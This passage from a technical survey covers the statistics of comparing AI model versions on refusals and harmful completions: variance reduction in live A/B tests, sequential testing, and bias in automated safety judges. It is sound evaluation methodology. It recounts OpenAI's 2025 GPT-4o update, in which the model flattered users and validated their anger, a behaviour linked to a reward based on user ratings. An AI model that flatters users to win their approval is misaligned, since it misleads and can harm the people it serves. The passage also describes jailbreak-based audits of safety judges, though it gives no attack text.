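Refusal is the easiest outcome for variance reduction. Responses are easy to label, so evaluators can often collect more of them and may not need a complicated adjustment. On borderline prompts, the topic and the old version's response are also likely to predict much of the variation in refusals.

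Combining a judge with expert labels is more valuable for harmful completions because each label takes longer to produce. The gain depends on the population. Pairing more than halved the required sample size in the jailbreak tests, but harmful completions are so rare in ordinary conversations that false flags can outnumber real violations.

Reducing the number of labels needed would help most in tests of deception, since an annotator may have to read an agent's entire record to decide whether it lied. But the number of scenarios often limits precision more than the number of labels does. If a test has only eight scenarios, writing forty new ones would usually improve precision more than adding a better judge.

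## Live A/B tests in industry

Most of the tests described so far used stored prompts, so the evaluator could give the same prompt to both versions. A developer can also compare versions on live traffic by giving each one to a random share of its users. Web companies have run such A/B tests for years, and several have published how much variance reduction helped. A live user normally sees only one version, which rules out pairing by prompt, so these companies mostly reduce variance with data about each user from before the test.

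### Assigning users to versions

A testing system usually combines each user's account number with the name of the test and scrambles the result into a number from 0 to 99. Users with numbers below 50 might get the new version and the rest the old one. Each user's number stays the same throughout the test, so they keep the same version. Another test has a different name, so it divides the users differently.

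Assigning each message separately would produce many more units, but the new version would often continue conversations that the old one had begun, and its replies would influence later messages sent to the old version. This would blur the difference between the two.

If the developer assigns users to model versions, the analysis should also treat the user as the unit, because one user's messages resemble each other. Suppose a chatbot's users each send about 50 messages a week. A tenth of them work on sensitive topics and get an average of two refusals a week, while the others average one every twenty weeks. The overall average is 0.245 refusals per user per week, or about 0.5% of messages. If all users had the same refusal rate, the variance of a user's weekly count would also be about 0.245. It is actually 0.587, because some users get far more refusals than others. An evaluator who treated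 the messages as independent would get false alarms about 21% of the time instead of 5%.

Some tests need even larger units. DoorDash, a food delivery company, tests changes to its delivery system by switching whole markets back and forth between two algorithms, which is called a switchback test. Orders in the same market share couriers, so an algorithm that speeds up one order can delay another.

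A live test also measures the combined effect of the version change and users' reactions to it. After a refusal, some users rephrase the request and others give up, so the number of refusals per user depends on their behaviour as well as the model's. A developer may care about this effect, but it can differ from the result of an offline test.

### CUPED step by step

To apply CUPED to refusals, a developer would:

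1. choose a period before the test, such as the previous four weeks;
2. count each user's refusals in that period, $X_i$;
3. count each user's refusals during the test, $Y_i$, and fit the slope $\theta$ of $Y$ on $X$;
4. replace each user's count with $Y_i-\theta(X_i-\bar X)$, where $\bar X$ is the average over both groups;
5. compare the average adjusted counts of the two groups.

This is the control-variate estimator, with the user's past as the auxiliary signal. For a one-week test of the chatbot, $\theta$ is about 0.21. Suppose users average 0.245 refusals during the test on the old version and 0.240 on the new one, a fall of 0.005. Suppose also that, by chance, the new version's users averaged 0.02 more refusals than the old version's users in the four weeks before the test. CUPED subtracts 0.21 × 0.02, or about 0.004, from the new version's average, so the estimated fall becomes 0.009.

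*Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2013) introduced CUPED and reported that it cut variance, and so the number of users needed, by about 50% on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Microsoft's *Deep Dive Into Variance Reduction* expresses such reductions as an "effective traffic multiplier", $1/(1-R^2)$, where $R^2$ is the share of variance explained by users' pre-experiment data. A 50% reduction gives a multiplier of 2.

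The gain depends partly on the length of the history. Suppose users' average weekly counts have mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, and individual refusals otherwise arrive at random. With $T_0$ weeks of history and a test of $T_1$ weeks, the share of variance removed is

$$\rho^2=\frac{T_0v}{T_0v+\mu}\times\frac{T_1v}{T_1v+\mu}$$

For the chatbot, $\mu$ is 0.245 and $v$ is 0.342:

| History | Variance removed, one-week test | Variance removed, four-week test |
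|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 34% | 49% |
| 4 weeks | 49% | 72% |
| 12 weeks | 55% | 80% |
| Unlimited | 58% | 85% |

Most of the gain comes from the first few weeks. The formula also assumes that habits never change, so very old data would help less than the table suggests.

New users have no history, so the variance reduction shrinks roughly in proportion to their share. If four in ten users are new and their counts vary as much as everyone else's, the 49% reduction from four weeks of history falls to about 30%. A longer test can also bring in more new users, which offsets some of the benefit of collecting more data on each user.

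The choice of metric can matter more than either of these. In a 12-week sample of week-long tests, Microsoft found that on one part of a product, more than 68% of metrics had a multiplier of 1.05 or less, meaning CUPED removed under 5% of the variance. On another part, most metrics had a multiplier above 1.2. Etsy reports in *Reducing experiment duration with predicted control variates* that its first version of CUPED cut variance by only 7% on average and 30% at best. The metrics included the share of visitors who buy something, and Etsy notes that people's purchases are less predictable than their visits.

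### Netflix's comparison of three methods

A company can use the same user data to reduce variance either when it assigns users to groups or when it analyses the results. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments*, Xie and Aurisset (2016) compared the two approaches at Netflix. For each method, they split groups of real users into two halves 100,000 times and gave both halves the same treatment. The true difference was always zero, so the spread of the estimates showed how precise each method was.

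The tests measured whether users kept their subscriptions and whether their streaming hours exceeded each of seven thresholds. For existing users, CUPED cut the variance of all seven streaming metrics by about 40%, using the same metric from before the test. Post-stratification did equally well with the same information. For new users, every method reduced variance very little, because the information available at sign-up correlated only weakly with the outcomes (0.2 to 0.4). Reductions were also small for subscription renewals, even among existing users.

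Netflix built a system for stratified assignment, which balances the groups as users enter the test. Each stratum had its own queue, divided into blocks of 100 places. In a test with two equal groups, each block had 50 places for each version, in random order. This guaranteed balance only when users filled a whole block. Netflix also needed many machines to handle the traffic, each with its own queues, which left more blocks partly filled. For existing users, the variance reduction with many machines was less than half what a single machine would have achieved.

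Xie and Aurisset therefore recommended making the correction afterwards, with post-stratification or CUPED. This fits Miratrix and colleagues' finding that stratifying in advance adds little precision in large samples. It also means AI developers can adjust a live test without changing how they assign users.

In Netflix's results, CUPED helps least for new users. The company bases its product decisions mainly on these users because they have not grown used to the old product. A chatbot developer could have a similar problem with misuse, because someone who opens a new account after a ban would have no history in the test.

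### Predictions as covariates

A single earlier metric may miss much of what a company knows about its users. At DoorDash, each delivery is also a new event with no earlier value of its own. *Improving Experimental Power through Control Using Predictions as Covariate (CUPAC)* (Li, 2020) describes how DoorDash trained a machine-learning model on past deliveries to predict how long each order would take. The model used information such as the restaurant's usual preparation time, the expected travel time and the supply of couriers. DoorDash then used the prediction as the covariate in a regression.

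In simulations of tests with 80% power to detect a five-second change in delivery time, CUPAC shortened the tests by nearly 40% compared with no adjustment, and by 15% to 20% compared with other adjustments. Li reports that CUPAC shortened DoorDash's real switchback tests by more than 25%.

If a company trains the prediction model on data from the test itself, the model can overfit. Its predictions for those users would then be close to their actual outcomes, including any effect of the new version, and adjusting for the predictions would remove much of the real difference. Guo, Li and colleagues (*Machine Learning for Variance Reduction in Online Experiments*, 2021) avoided this at Facebook by cross-fitting, which means they split the users into groups and predicted each group's outcomes with a model trained on the others. Two groups were enough for good results.

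The method enters machine-learning predictions into Lin's regression with separate slopes, so even useless predictions would not reduce precision in large samples. On 48 metrics that Facebook commonly monitored, it had over 70% lower variance than a plain comparison and about 19% lower variance than adjusting only for the earlier value of the same metric. These figures imply that the simple adjustment alone removed roughly 63% of the variance, so most of the gain did not require machine learning.

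Machine learning made more difference at Etsy, where the average variance reduction rose from 7% with CUPED to 27% with CUPAC. The company estimates that this shortens an average test by almost three days. Its new model used over 100 pieces of information about each visitor, while CUPED had used three, so the extra data may explain much of the improvement. The reduction varied from 2% to 77% between metrics and experiments. An AI developer would need to measure the gain on its own refusal or harm metric before planning a smaller test around it.

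### Adding data gathered during the test

Users' behaviour during a test often predicts the outcome better than their behaviour before it, and it is available for new users too. But the new version may have changed this behaviour, in which case adjusting for it can bias the result. Lin and Crespo developed a method that uses only signals with the same average in both groups.

The method first uses CUPAC to predict each user's outcome from pre-test data. It then regresses the remaining prediction errors on the chosen signals from the test and subtracts what those signals explain. Because this second stage is linear, only the signals' averages have to match between the groups.

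The researchers chose the signals by testing each candidate for a difference between the groups in 29 Etsy experiments and combining the results, which left 23 signals. Adding these to the 117 pre-test signals raised the correlation between predicted and actual purchases by 0.02 to over 0.14, depending on the experiment. For scale, a rise from 0.50 to 0.60 would increase the share of variance removed from 25% to 36%.

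Lin and Crespo acknowledge that a non-significant difference does not prove that a signal is balanced. They recommend also asking whether the change could plausibly affect the signal, and leaving out any signal that is in doubt, because wrongly excluding one only loses some precision.

That advice would exclude nearly everything in a comparison of chatbot versions. Etsy's experiments might change a button or a ranking, leaving much of a visitor's behaviour unchanged. A new model can change how long conversations last, what users ask next and whether they come back. The first message each user sends during the test should be safe to use, because the user writes it before seeing any response from the assigned version. A developer could classify the message's topic or predict how likely it is to be refused, and this would also work for new users.

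### Refusals and harmful completions

Refusals seem well suited to CUPED because they are fairly frequent and some users regularly ask about sensitive subjects. The United Nations University reports that an earlier generation of Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters for dangerous requests, wrongly flagged 0.38% of production traffic. At that rate, someone who sends 50 messages a week would be wrongly blocked about once every five weeks. Refusals are therefore much less rare when counted over a user's whole week than for a single message.

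In the chatbot example, detecting a 5% relative fall in every user's refusal rate would take about 59,000 users per version in a one-week test. CUPED with four weeks of history would reduce this to about 30,000, mainly by removing much of the variance that arises because refusals cluster among certain users. Past behavior can predict only the variance that comes from differences between users, which is 0.342 of the total 0.587. The other 0.245 comes from the random timing of individual refusals.

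For rare harms, this random part is nearly all of the variance. Suppose harmful completions follow the same pattern as refusals but are a hundred times rarer, so a tenth of users get one every 50 weeks on average and the rest almost never do. Four weeks of history would remove only 0.07% of the variance in a one-week test, because almost every user would have a count of zero, including nearly all of those at higher risk. Even unlimited history would remove only 1.4%.

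Najmi (2016), in *LSOS experiments*, described the same problem at Google, where many important metrics depend on rare events. In one example, an average of 2% of visits end in a purchase. The rate varies between 1% and 3% over the day, but adjusting for the hour removes less than 0.3% of the variance.

Najmi also considered a classifier that identifies visits that will definitely not end in a purchase. If it rules out 95% of the visits without a purchase and never rules out one with a purchase, adjusting for its output removes 28% of the variance. If harmful completions make up 0.05% of responses, about the rate that OpenAI simulated for disallowed sexual content from GPT-5.5, an equally accurate classifier would remove only 1%. To halve the variance, it would have to rule out 99.95% of harmless responses without ruling out any harmful ones.

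History would be much more informative if a few people deliberately caused most of the harm. If one user in a thousand accounted for all the harmful completions in the example, four weeks of history would remove 64% of the variance. But this concentration would also make the unadjusted variance 3.4 times as high, so the adjusted test would still need about 21% more users than if the harm were spread more widely.

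Large services may have enough users to detect changes in rare harms without any adjustment. Detecting a halving of harmful completions in the original example would take about 19,400 users per version, which is few for a popular chatbot. But those users would receive nearly a million responses per version in a week, so an automated judge would have to label most of them. It would be better to put effort into correcting the judge's errors, using gold labels for a random sample of flagged and unflagged responses, than into a more elaborate model of users' histories.

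### The cost of looking early

A live test produces new results every day, and a developer has good reason to look at them, since a harmful version should not stay in use for longer than necessary. But checking repeatedly and stopping at the first significant result raises the false alarm rate. If two versions are equally harmful, the measured difference still drifts up and down as data arrive. Each check is another chance to catch it beyond 1.96 standard errors:

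| Evenly spaced checks | False alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

The false positive rate rises more slowly than it would with independent tests, because each check includes the data from the previous ones, but it would still approach 100% with endless checks. Stopping early also tends to exaggerate the difference, since the test stops when chance has pushed the estimate unusually far from zero.

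A valid sequential test uses higher thresholds, so that the false alarm rate over all the checks is 5%. For the fall in harm rate from 1.0% to 0.5%, with 80% power, the main options are:

| Plan | Threshold in standard errors | Maximum responses per version |
|---|---|---|
| One check at the end | 1.96 | 4,670 |
| Five checks, O'Brien–Fleming rule | 4.56 at first, falling to 2.04 | 4,800 |
| Five checks, Pocock rule | 2.41 each time | 5,740 |
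| Continuous checks | 3.04 at its lowest | About 8,900 |

The O'Brien–Fleming rule makes early stopping very difficult, so it requires only about 3% more responses. The Pocock rule uses the same threshold at every check and requires 23% more. Continuous checking, which allows the developer to stop after any response, nearly doubles the number required, much as Kotawala found for accuracy tests. These are maximums, and a test will often end well before reaching them if the true difference is large.

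The O'Brien–Fleming rule requires fewer extra samples than the Pocock rule, but it is a poor choice for catching a harmful version quickly. By the first of five checks, the old version would have produced about nine harmful responses. The new version would have to produce about 42 to cross the O'Brien–Fleming threshold, compared with about 23 for the Pocock threshold. A developer could use a low threshold for withdrawing the new version and a high one for declaring it safer, because a mistaken withdrawal usually causes only a delay.

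A 50% variance reduction like Bing's would offset almost all of the extra users that continuous checking requires, so a developer could monitor refusals every day with about as many users as a single unadjusted test needs. For rare harms, where adjusting for a user's history removes little variance, the developer would need more data or fewer checks.

### Published tests of AI products

No AI developer appears to have published a randomised live test from 2025 or 2026 that compares model versions on refusals, harmful completions or deception. Some studies come close. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) studied how refusals relate to user preferences in nearly 50,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons, but voters there see two models' responses side by side. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) tested four chatbot products from the outside for harms, without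 assigning real users to different versions. It is therefore unknown how much CUPED would reduce the variance of a real safety metric.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company uses live tests and recounts an update that went wrong. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI, it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

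The update had positive results in an A/B test, and most of its offline tests also looked good. OpenAI first checks a new model with offline tests, expert testers and safety evaluations, then gives it to a small number of users. It compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of responses, and how they use the product. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update.

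Measuring these metrics more precisely would not have prevented the mistake. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a test on even 0.1% of them would have included half a million people. If users preferred the more agreeable model, CUPED would have narrowed the confidence interval around a misleading improvement.

The metrics were also closely tied to the likely cause. OpenAI had added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. A model trained to earn better ratings is likely to do well on a test that partly relies on those ratings, whether or not it has become more sycophantic. The test probably also gave too little weight to long-term effects. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), was that it had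 "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

None of OpenAI's pre-release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. A small test might have caught the change, since it was large enough for users to notice within days. For example, if the share of sycophantic responses had risen from 10% to 20%, detecting the rise with 80% power would have taken only about 200 labelled responses per version. OpenAI later said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block releases over problems such as deception or sycophancy, even if the A/B results looked good.

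## Audits of automated judges whose errors differ between versions

A developer who monitors a million responses a week has to leave most of the labelling to an automated judge. Even when the same judge labels both versions, its mistakes do not cancel in the comparison if its error rates differ between the versions.

### How unequal errors create or hide a difference

For version $v$, let $r_v$ be the true harm rate, $s_v$ the judge's sensitivity, $c_v$ its specificity and $p_v$ the share of responses it flags. Applying the earlier formula for the flagged share to each version and subtracting gives

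$$p_{\text{new}}-p_{\text{old}}=J_{\text{old}}(r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}})+r_{\text{new}}(s_{\text{new}}-s_{\text{old}})-(1-r_{\text{new}})(c_{\text{new}}-c_{\text{old}})$$

The first term is the true version difference multiplied by Youden's J. If the judge has the same error rates on both versions, only this term remains, so the judge understates the difference but gets its direction right. The other two terms can make equally harmful versions appear different.

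Suppose the judge detects 80% of harmful responses from either version, but its specificity is 0.99 on the old version and 0.985 on the new one:

| True harm rate, old → new | Specificity, old → new | Responses flagged, old → new | Apparent difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% → 1.0% | 0.99 → 0.985 | 1.79% → 2.29% | +0.50 points |
| 1.0% → 0.5% | 0.99 → 0.99 | 1.79% → 1.40% | −0.40 points |
| 1.0% → 0.5% | 0.99 → 0.985 | 1.79% → 1.89% | +0.10 points |

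In the first row, the two versions are equally harmful, but the new one looks worse by half a point. In the last row, the new version has half the harm rate of the old one but still looks slightly worse. With 4,670 judged responses per version, the false difference in the first row would be statistically significant about 40% of the time, and with 50,000 it would be significant almost every time.

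At a 1% harm rate, this half-point change in specificity has the same effect as a change of about 50 percentage points in sensitivity, because harmless responses are so much more common.

The problem does not show up in overall accuracy. The judge in the first row is right about 98.8% of the old version's responses and 98.3% of the new one's. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points to a long-known result in epidemiology that the bias in a comparison depends on the difference between the groups' signed errors. Here the judge overstates the harm rate by 0.79 points for the old version and 1.29 points for the new one, so the comparison is off by the difference, 0.50 points.

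A judge's error rates can differ between versions even if it treats both versions alike. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) separates errors that depend on the mix of tasks from errors specific to one version. The mix matters if, for example, a new version stops failing on requests where the harm is obvious but keeps failing where it is subtle. The judge would then miss a larger share of the new version's harmful responses, even though it would judge the same response identically from either version. An error specific to one version could arise if the new version explains its refusals at length and the judge mistakes the explanations for harmful content.

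### The Rogan–Gladen correction

An evaluator who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can work backwards from the flag rate to the harm rate:

$$\hat r=\frac{\hat p-(1-c)}{J}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The numerator subtracts the flag rate the judge would produce if every response were harmless. The result is divided by J because a harmful response raises the chance of a flag by only J. For the old version in the example, (1.79% − 1%) / 0.79 gives the true rate of 1%.

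Dividing by J also magnifies any error in the numerator, by a factor of 1.27 when J is 0.79 and by 5 when J is 0.2. The specificity must be estimated from human labels, so it has error too. A specificity of 0.99 measured on 1,000 harmless responses has a standard error of 0.31 points, which adds 0.39 points to the standard error of the estimated harm rate.

If the gold labels come from a random sample of the version under test, PPI gives a more precise estimate than the Rogan–Gladen correction. For the old version in the example, PPI with unlimited judge scores has 0.65 times the variance of gold labels alone. The Rogan–Gladen correction has $(1-\rho^2)/\rho^2$ times the variance of gold labels alone, or 1.86 times here, so ignoring the judge would be better than applying the correction. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found PPI-type methods more precise,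 especially when the judge is close to guessing. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a judge's estimated error rates to test whether a model's failure rate is acceptably low. This test beat one using the human labels alone only when the judge had high sensitivity and few false flags.

The appeal of the Rogan–Gladen correction is that an evaluator can reuse it. PPI needs gold labels from each version, but a developer who has already measured the judge's error rates on the old version could apply them to the new one without buying any more labels. In the comparison, the shared specificity even cancels:

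$$\hat r_{\text{new}}-\hat r_{\text{old}}=\frac{\hat p_{\text{new}}-\hat p_{\text{old}}}{J}$$

But this is just the raw difference divided by a constant. If J is positive, the correction cannot fix a wrong sign, and it barely changes the statistical significance because the standard error is divided by the same constant. If the judge's specificity has changed, the correction enlarges the false difference this creates. In the first row of the table, the false half-point difference becomes 0.63 points.

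### Fiedler's tests of shared calibration

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this mistake with algebra, simulations and real judges. In the notation above, reusing the old version's error rates biases the new version's estimated rate by

$$\frac{r_{\text{new}}(s_{\text{new}}-s_{\text{old}})-(1-r_{\text{new}})(c_{\text{new}}-c_{\text{old}})}{J_{\text{old}}}$$

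In the simulations, one model was truly 5 percentage points more accurate than the other, and the judge's sensitivity equalled its specificity. Fiedler first varied the judge's J on the weaker model and kept J on the better model 0.05 higher. Even at moderate values of J, the shared correction's 95% intervals contained the true difference too rarely. Fiedler then fixed J at 0.3 on the weaker model and increased it on the better one. Once the gap in J reached 0.3, the shared correction had more bias and worse coverage than the raw scores. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed much of the bias but left very noisy estimates. PPI with labels from both models had coverage close to 95% throughout.

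The real comparison used questions from MMLU-Pro and two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The gold labels came from the answer key. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. For the shared correction, Fiedler treated Qwen as an existing model with human labels and Gemma as a challenger with none.

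On the 717 biology questions, Gemma was truly 4.8 points more accurate. The estimates of its lead, in percentage points with 95% intervals, were:

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Shared correction | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Separate corrections | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
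| PPI, same number of labels as shared correction | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |
| PPI, twice as many labels | 14.2 (9.0 to 19.5) | 13.3 (8.2 to 18.5) |

Both judges accepted about 98% of Qwen's correct solutions but only 75% of Gemma's, so the raw scores put the wrong model ahead. The shared correction divides −12.7 by Mistral Large's J on Qwen, 0.38, which gives −33. On Gemma, J was only 0.09 for Mistral Large and 0.18 for Gemma 4 31B, which is why the separate corrections produced very wide intervals.

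PPI got the sign of the lead right but estimated it at about three times its true size, and three of its four intervals missed the true value. The calibration questions were a random sample, so PPI's estimates should be unbiased on average over many samples. But Fiedler used one split of the questions throughout, so an unrepresentative calibration set could have shifted all four estimates together. The errors are therefore weak evidence of a general fault in PPI, but they show how far off its estimates can be with a single small calibration set.

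The mathematics questions are a more worrying case because the warning signs were weak. The two models were almost equally accurate, with Gemma ahead by 0.3 points, and neither judge's J differed significantly between them. Yet Gemma trailed by 4.6 and 3.8 points on the raw scores, and by 8.9 and 5.7 points after the shared correction, and all four differences were statistically significant. PPI gave estimates between −0.9 and −0.4, and its intervals contained the true difference.

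Raw scores sometimes gave an accurate difference by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large overestimated both models' accuracy by similar amounts, so it estimated a difference of 2.5 points when the true difference was 2.6.

Fiedler's comparison involved two models from different developers, weak judges and an outcome that occurs about 75% of the time. Successive versions of one model may be more alike, so the judge's error rates may differ less between them. But a developer looking for a half-point difference can tolerate only a tiny change in those error rates.

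### When a shared correction is valid

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue for the Rogan–Gladen correction because it can remain valid when the labelled responses and the test responses come from different populations. They assume the true rate may change between the two populations but the judge's sensitivity and specificity do not.

One simulation used a test set with a true accuracy of 50% and calibration sets with accuracies from 25% to 75%. The Rogan–Gladen correction stayed unbiased, but PPI did not, because a judge's average error depends on the share of responses that are correct. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, untuned PPI calibrated at 25% accuracy would estimate the test accuracy at 40%.

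This does not contradict Fiedler's results, because Lee and colleagues gave PPI labels from the wrong population, while Fiedler gave it labels from each model. They disagree about how often the judge's error rates will stay the same. Lee and colleagues consider stable error rates realistic because evaluators commonly use the same judge and instructions for both sets of responses. Fiedler also kept the judge and instructions the same for both models, but the judges' sensitivity still differed by more than 20 points on biology.

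Lee and colleagues acknowledge that response length, style or prompt type could break the assumption. They suggest measuring error rates separately for, say, short and long responses, correcting each group and then combining the results. This would help if the judge made more errors on long responses and the new version wrote more of them, but not if the judge's error rates on long responses also differed between the two versions.

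In their real-data test, they calibrated the judge on a random 10% of each model's comparisons, for six models on Chatbot Arena, and tested it on the rest, so the test did not show whether the error rates transfer between models. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. None of the seven judges they examined on this data was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to have lower variance than an estimate from human labels alone.

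### An audit of safety judges

Safety judges also perform differently on different models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with human labels on 6,642 responses to jailbreak attempts. The researchers used five attack methods to put 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. StrongREJECT, an automated judge, screened the responses, and hired labellers rated only those it flagged, on a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Responses rated 3 or more counted as harmful. In a check of 90 assignments, the researchers agreed with the labellers' verdicts 95% of the time.

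People considered only 1,437 of the flagged responses harmful, or 22%. The researchers then tested four other safety judges on 2,746 of the responses, chosen so that half were harmful for each combination of model and attack. Many of the judges had accuracy close to chance. On requests without a jailbreak, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Changing the threshold for a flag did not solve the problem.

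These accuracies apply only to responses that StrongREJECT had flagged. The screening removed most of the obvious refusals, which a judge would usually label correctly, so the audit does not show that safety judges are near chance on a whole test set. It also cannot provide the sensitivity and specificity for a Rogan–Gladen correction, because people did not label any responses that StrongREJECT had not flagged.

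The audit shows that judge errors can change a ranking of attacks. In one comparison, Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts at each request, had the highest measured success rate. It had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that people confirmed were harmful. Each attempt is another chance for a false flag, so a judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand would raise about ten false flags in 10,000 attempts.

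Adding more judges may not help, because on several requests the judges were nearly unanimous and still disagreed with the human labels. Restricting the test to the 41 requests that the judges labelled most accurately raised their average accuracy to 70%, but a developer who did this would no longer measure the original population of harms.

### Changes in the wording of the policy

A developer may edit the written policy that a judge applies between releases. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested whether edits that preserve the policy's meaning change the judge's verdicts. They used 500 records of AI agents' actions from two safety benchmarks and rewrote the policy in three ways: restructuring sentences, substituting synonyms, and moving the exceptions to a section at the front. All three annotators had to agree that a rewrite preserved the meaning.

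The researchers also ran the original policy three times to measure how often verdicts changed by chance, and subtracted that rate from the flip rate under the rewrites. For three of the four smaller judges, the rewrites changed a further 3.5% to 7.6% of verdicts. Moving the exceptions changed 6.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 6.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and 9.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.4-mini changed many verdicts under the rewrites, but nearly as many when it reran the original policy.

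Switching from a strict to a lenient policy had a much larger effect, changing between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe. The judges were therefore following the policy, though its layout also affected their verdicts.

Weng and colleagues call a flip unreasonable if an equivalent rewrite of the policy changes the verdict on a case that human labellers found clear. Unreasonable flips made up 18% to 43% of all flips for the smaller judges and 31% for the larger GPT-5.6 Sol. For GPT-5.6 Sol, however, the rewrites produced no more flips than rerunning the same policy, so its unreasonable flips could be ordinary random variation.

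The results are based mainly on one short policy, and the researchers deliberately included many more ambiguous cases than the benchmark contains. On the clear cases alone, the excess was still 2.7% to 6.5% for the four smaller judges. The study did not compare model versions. If both versions are judged under the same policy wording, a change in wording biases the comparison only if it affects them unequally. Comparing new scores with stored scores from an earlier release is riskier, since even a few percent of verdicts moving in one direction would obscure a half-point difference.

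### A drifting judge or a drifting system

Stored scores can also become outdated because the judge has changed. A company that uses a judge over the internet may not know when its provider updates the model. In continuous monitoring, a falling score could then mean a worse product or a stricter judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes separating these two causes with anchors, a fixed set of old responses with human labels that the current judge keeps rescoring. A change in the product cannot affect the anchors, so a shift in their scores points to the judge.

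Li runs one test on the anchors and another on the new responses. Each test works like a series of bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed, and raises an alarm when the winnings pass a threshold. The thresholds limit each test's chance of a false alarm to 10%, however often the company checks. If the anchor test raises its alarm first, or within a set number of responses after the other test does, the method attributes the change to the judge.

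Li tested the method on ratings of chatbot answers and of summaries, using 200 anchors and rescoring one after every five new responses. When Gemini 3.5 Flash silently replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, average scores rose by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. It never attributed the change to the product, but this was partly guaranteed because the product test can detect only falling scores.

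Stricter scoring instructions were a harder test because they lowered the scores. The method attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 runs on summaries. In half of these runs the product had also become worse, but the method is not designed to report both changes. A common alternative, repeating an ordinary significance test on a rolling window, raised false alarms in 75% of the chatbot-answer runs in which nothing had changed.

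The results depend heavily on the number of anchors. With only 50 anchors and one rescored after every 20 responses, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs where only the judge had changed. The better configuration cost about 64% as much as scoring every response with the expensive judge, and it missed about a third of the real product regressions on chatbot answers.

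Anchors cannot detect the error in the worked example. If an unchanged judge wrongly flags the new version's style more often, its scores on the old anchors stay the same, and the method would attribute the extra flags to the product. Rare harms would also require many more anchors, since 200 harmless ones produce an average of only two false flags at a specificity of 0.99 and three at 0.985. In an offline test, an evaluator can avoid drift more simply by storing both versions' responses and scoring them together with the same judge and policy.

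### Assuming only bounded error

An evaluator who cannot measure the judge's error rates exactly may still be able to put bounds on them. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) uses bounds on sensitivity and specificity to calculate a range for the true rate. Suppose the judge's sensitivity is 0.8 on both versions and its specificity on each is between 0.985 and 0.99. Flag rates of 1.79% and 2.29% are then compatible with harm rates of 0.37% to 1.0% for the old version and 1.0% to 1.63% for the new one. The new version's harm rate could be as much as 1.26 percentage points higher than the old version's, or about the same. Collecting more judge scores would not narrow this range.

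*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rates measured on one agent do not generally carry over to another. In its proposed procedure, the evaluator corrects the judge's scores only where the labelled cases cover the kind of behaviour under test and the judge is informative, and otherwise reports a similar range. People also audit a random sample with known selection probabilities. No one has yet run the full procedure with live judges.

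*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) instead uses limits on the judge's error rates to produce a single estimate. The method searches for the failure rate, and the judge's sensitivity and false-flag rate, that best explain a small set of human labels and a large set of judge scores. It keeps the judge's error rates within 75% credible intervals calculated from the human labels, so that a few unusual labels cannot lead to implausible values.

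This method reduced the mean squared error by about 9% compared with the best existing methods in a test of unsafe responses from the open model Alpaca-7B. Applying it separately to groups of responses with different judge confidence reduced the error by more than 30% when labels were scarce. Shen and colleagues measured these gains on single models and did not test comparisons between versions.

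They also analysed what happens if the evaluator fixes the judge's error rates at slightly wrong values. The variance falls as the sample grows but the bias doesn't, so a method without these constraints eventually does better. At a 1% failure rate, an error in the assumed false-flag rate causes 99 times as much bias as an equal error in the assumed sensitivity. Error-rate limits taken from an older version would therefore carry much the same risk as a shared correction.

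### Diagnostics to publish with a comparison

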